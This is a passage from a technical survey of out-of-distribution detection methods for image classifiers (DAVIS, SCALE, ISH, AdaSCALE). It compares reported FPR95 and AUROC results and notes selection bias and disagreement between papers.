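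On five far-OOD collections with Swin-B, adding the standard deviation lowered the FPR95 of a nearest-neighbour detector from 69.1% to 37.2%. Using the maximum lowered it only to 66.7%. The best earlier method in the comparison had an FPR95 of 49.6%, about 12 points above the 37.2% result, which Hassan and colleagues describe as a 25% reduction in relative terms. On near-OOD data, they report reductions of 25.5% for Swin-B, 12.0% for ConvNeXt-B and 2.6% for ResNet-50.

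These comparisons also involve some selection, because the main results pair DAVIS with whichever method worked best for each network, usually nearest neighbours for Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B and SCALE for older convolutional networks. A user without foreign images couldn't choose the method this way.

Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. Hassan and colleagues report an FPR95 of 68.0% for a nearest-neighbour detector on Swin-B and iNaturalist, while Kim and Yoon report 48.3%. Tuning on foreign images may explain some of the gap, but the two implementations differ in other ways too. In both papers, ASH-S and SCALE fail on Swin-B. On ConvNeXt-B, Hassan and colleagues found SCALE slightly better than the energy score, with a far-OOD FPR95 of 49.0% against 50.3%.

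### Shifted images of familiar classes

Xu and colleagues also used the SCALE factor in training. Their method, ISH, fine-tunes a network for ten epochs and gives images with larger factors more influence on the head's weights. With SCALE as the detector, near-OOD AUROC rose from 81.4% to 84.0%. Ten extra epochs of ordinary training raised it to 82.7%, so about half of the gain comes from ISH. Held-out accuracy was 76.7% with ISH and 76.8% with the extra ordinary training.

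*AdaSCALE* (2025) tested SCALE on a ResNet-50 trained with ISH and reported a lower near-OOD AUROC of 76.4%. In the "full-spectrum" setting, which also counts shifted images of the original classes as familiar, near-OOD AUROC fell to 48.4%, slightly worse than guessing, and far-OOD AUROC fell from 95.6% to 74.8%. A system that refuses every flagged image would therefore refuse many shifted photographs of known classes, including some the network classifies correctly.
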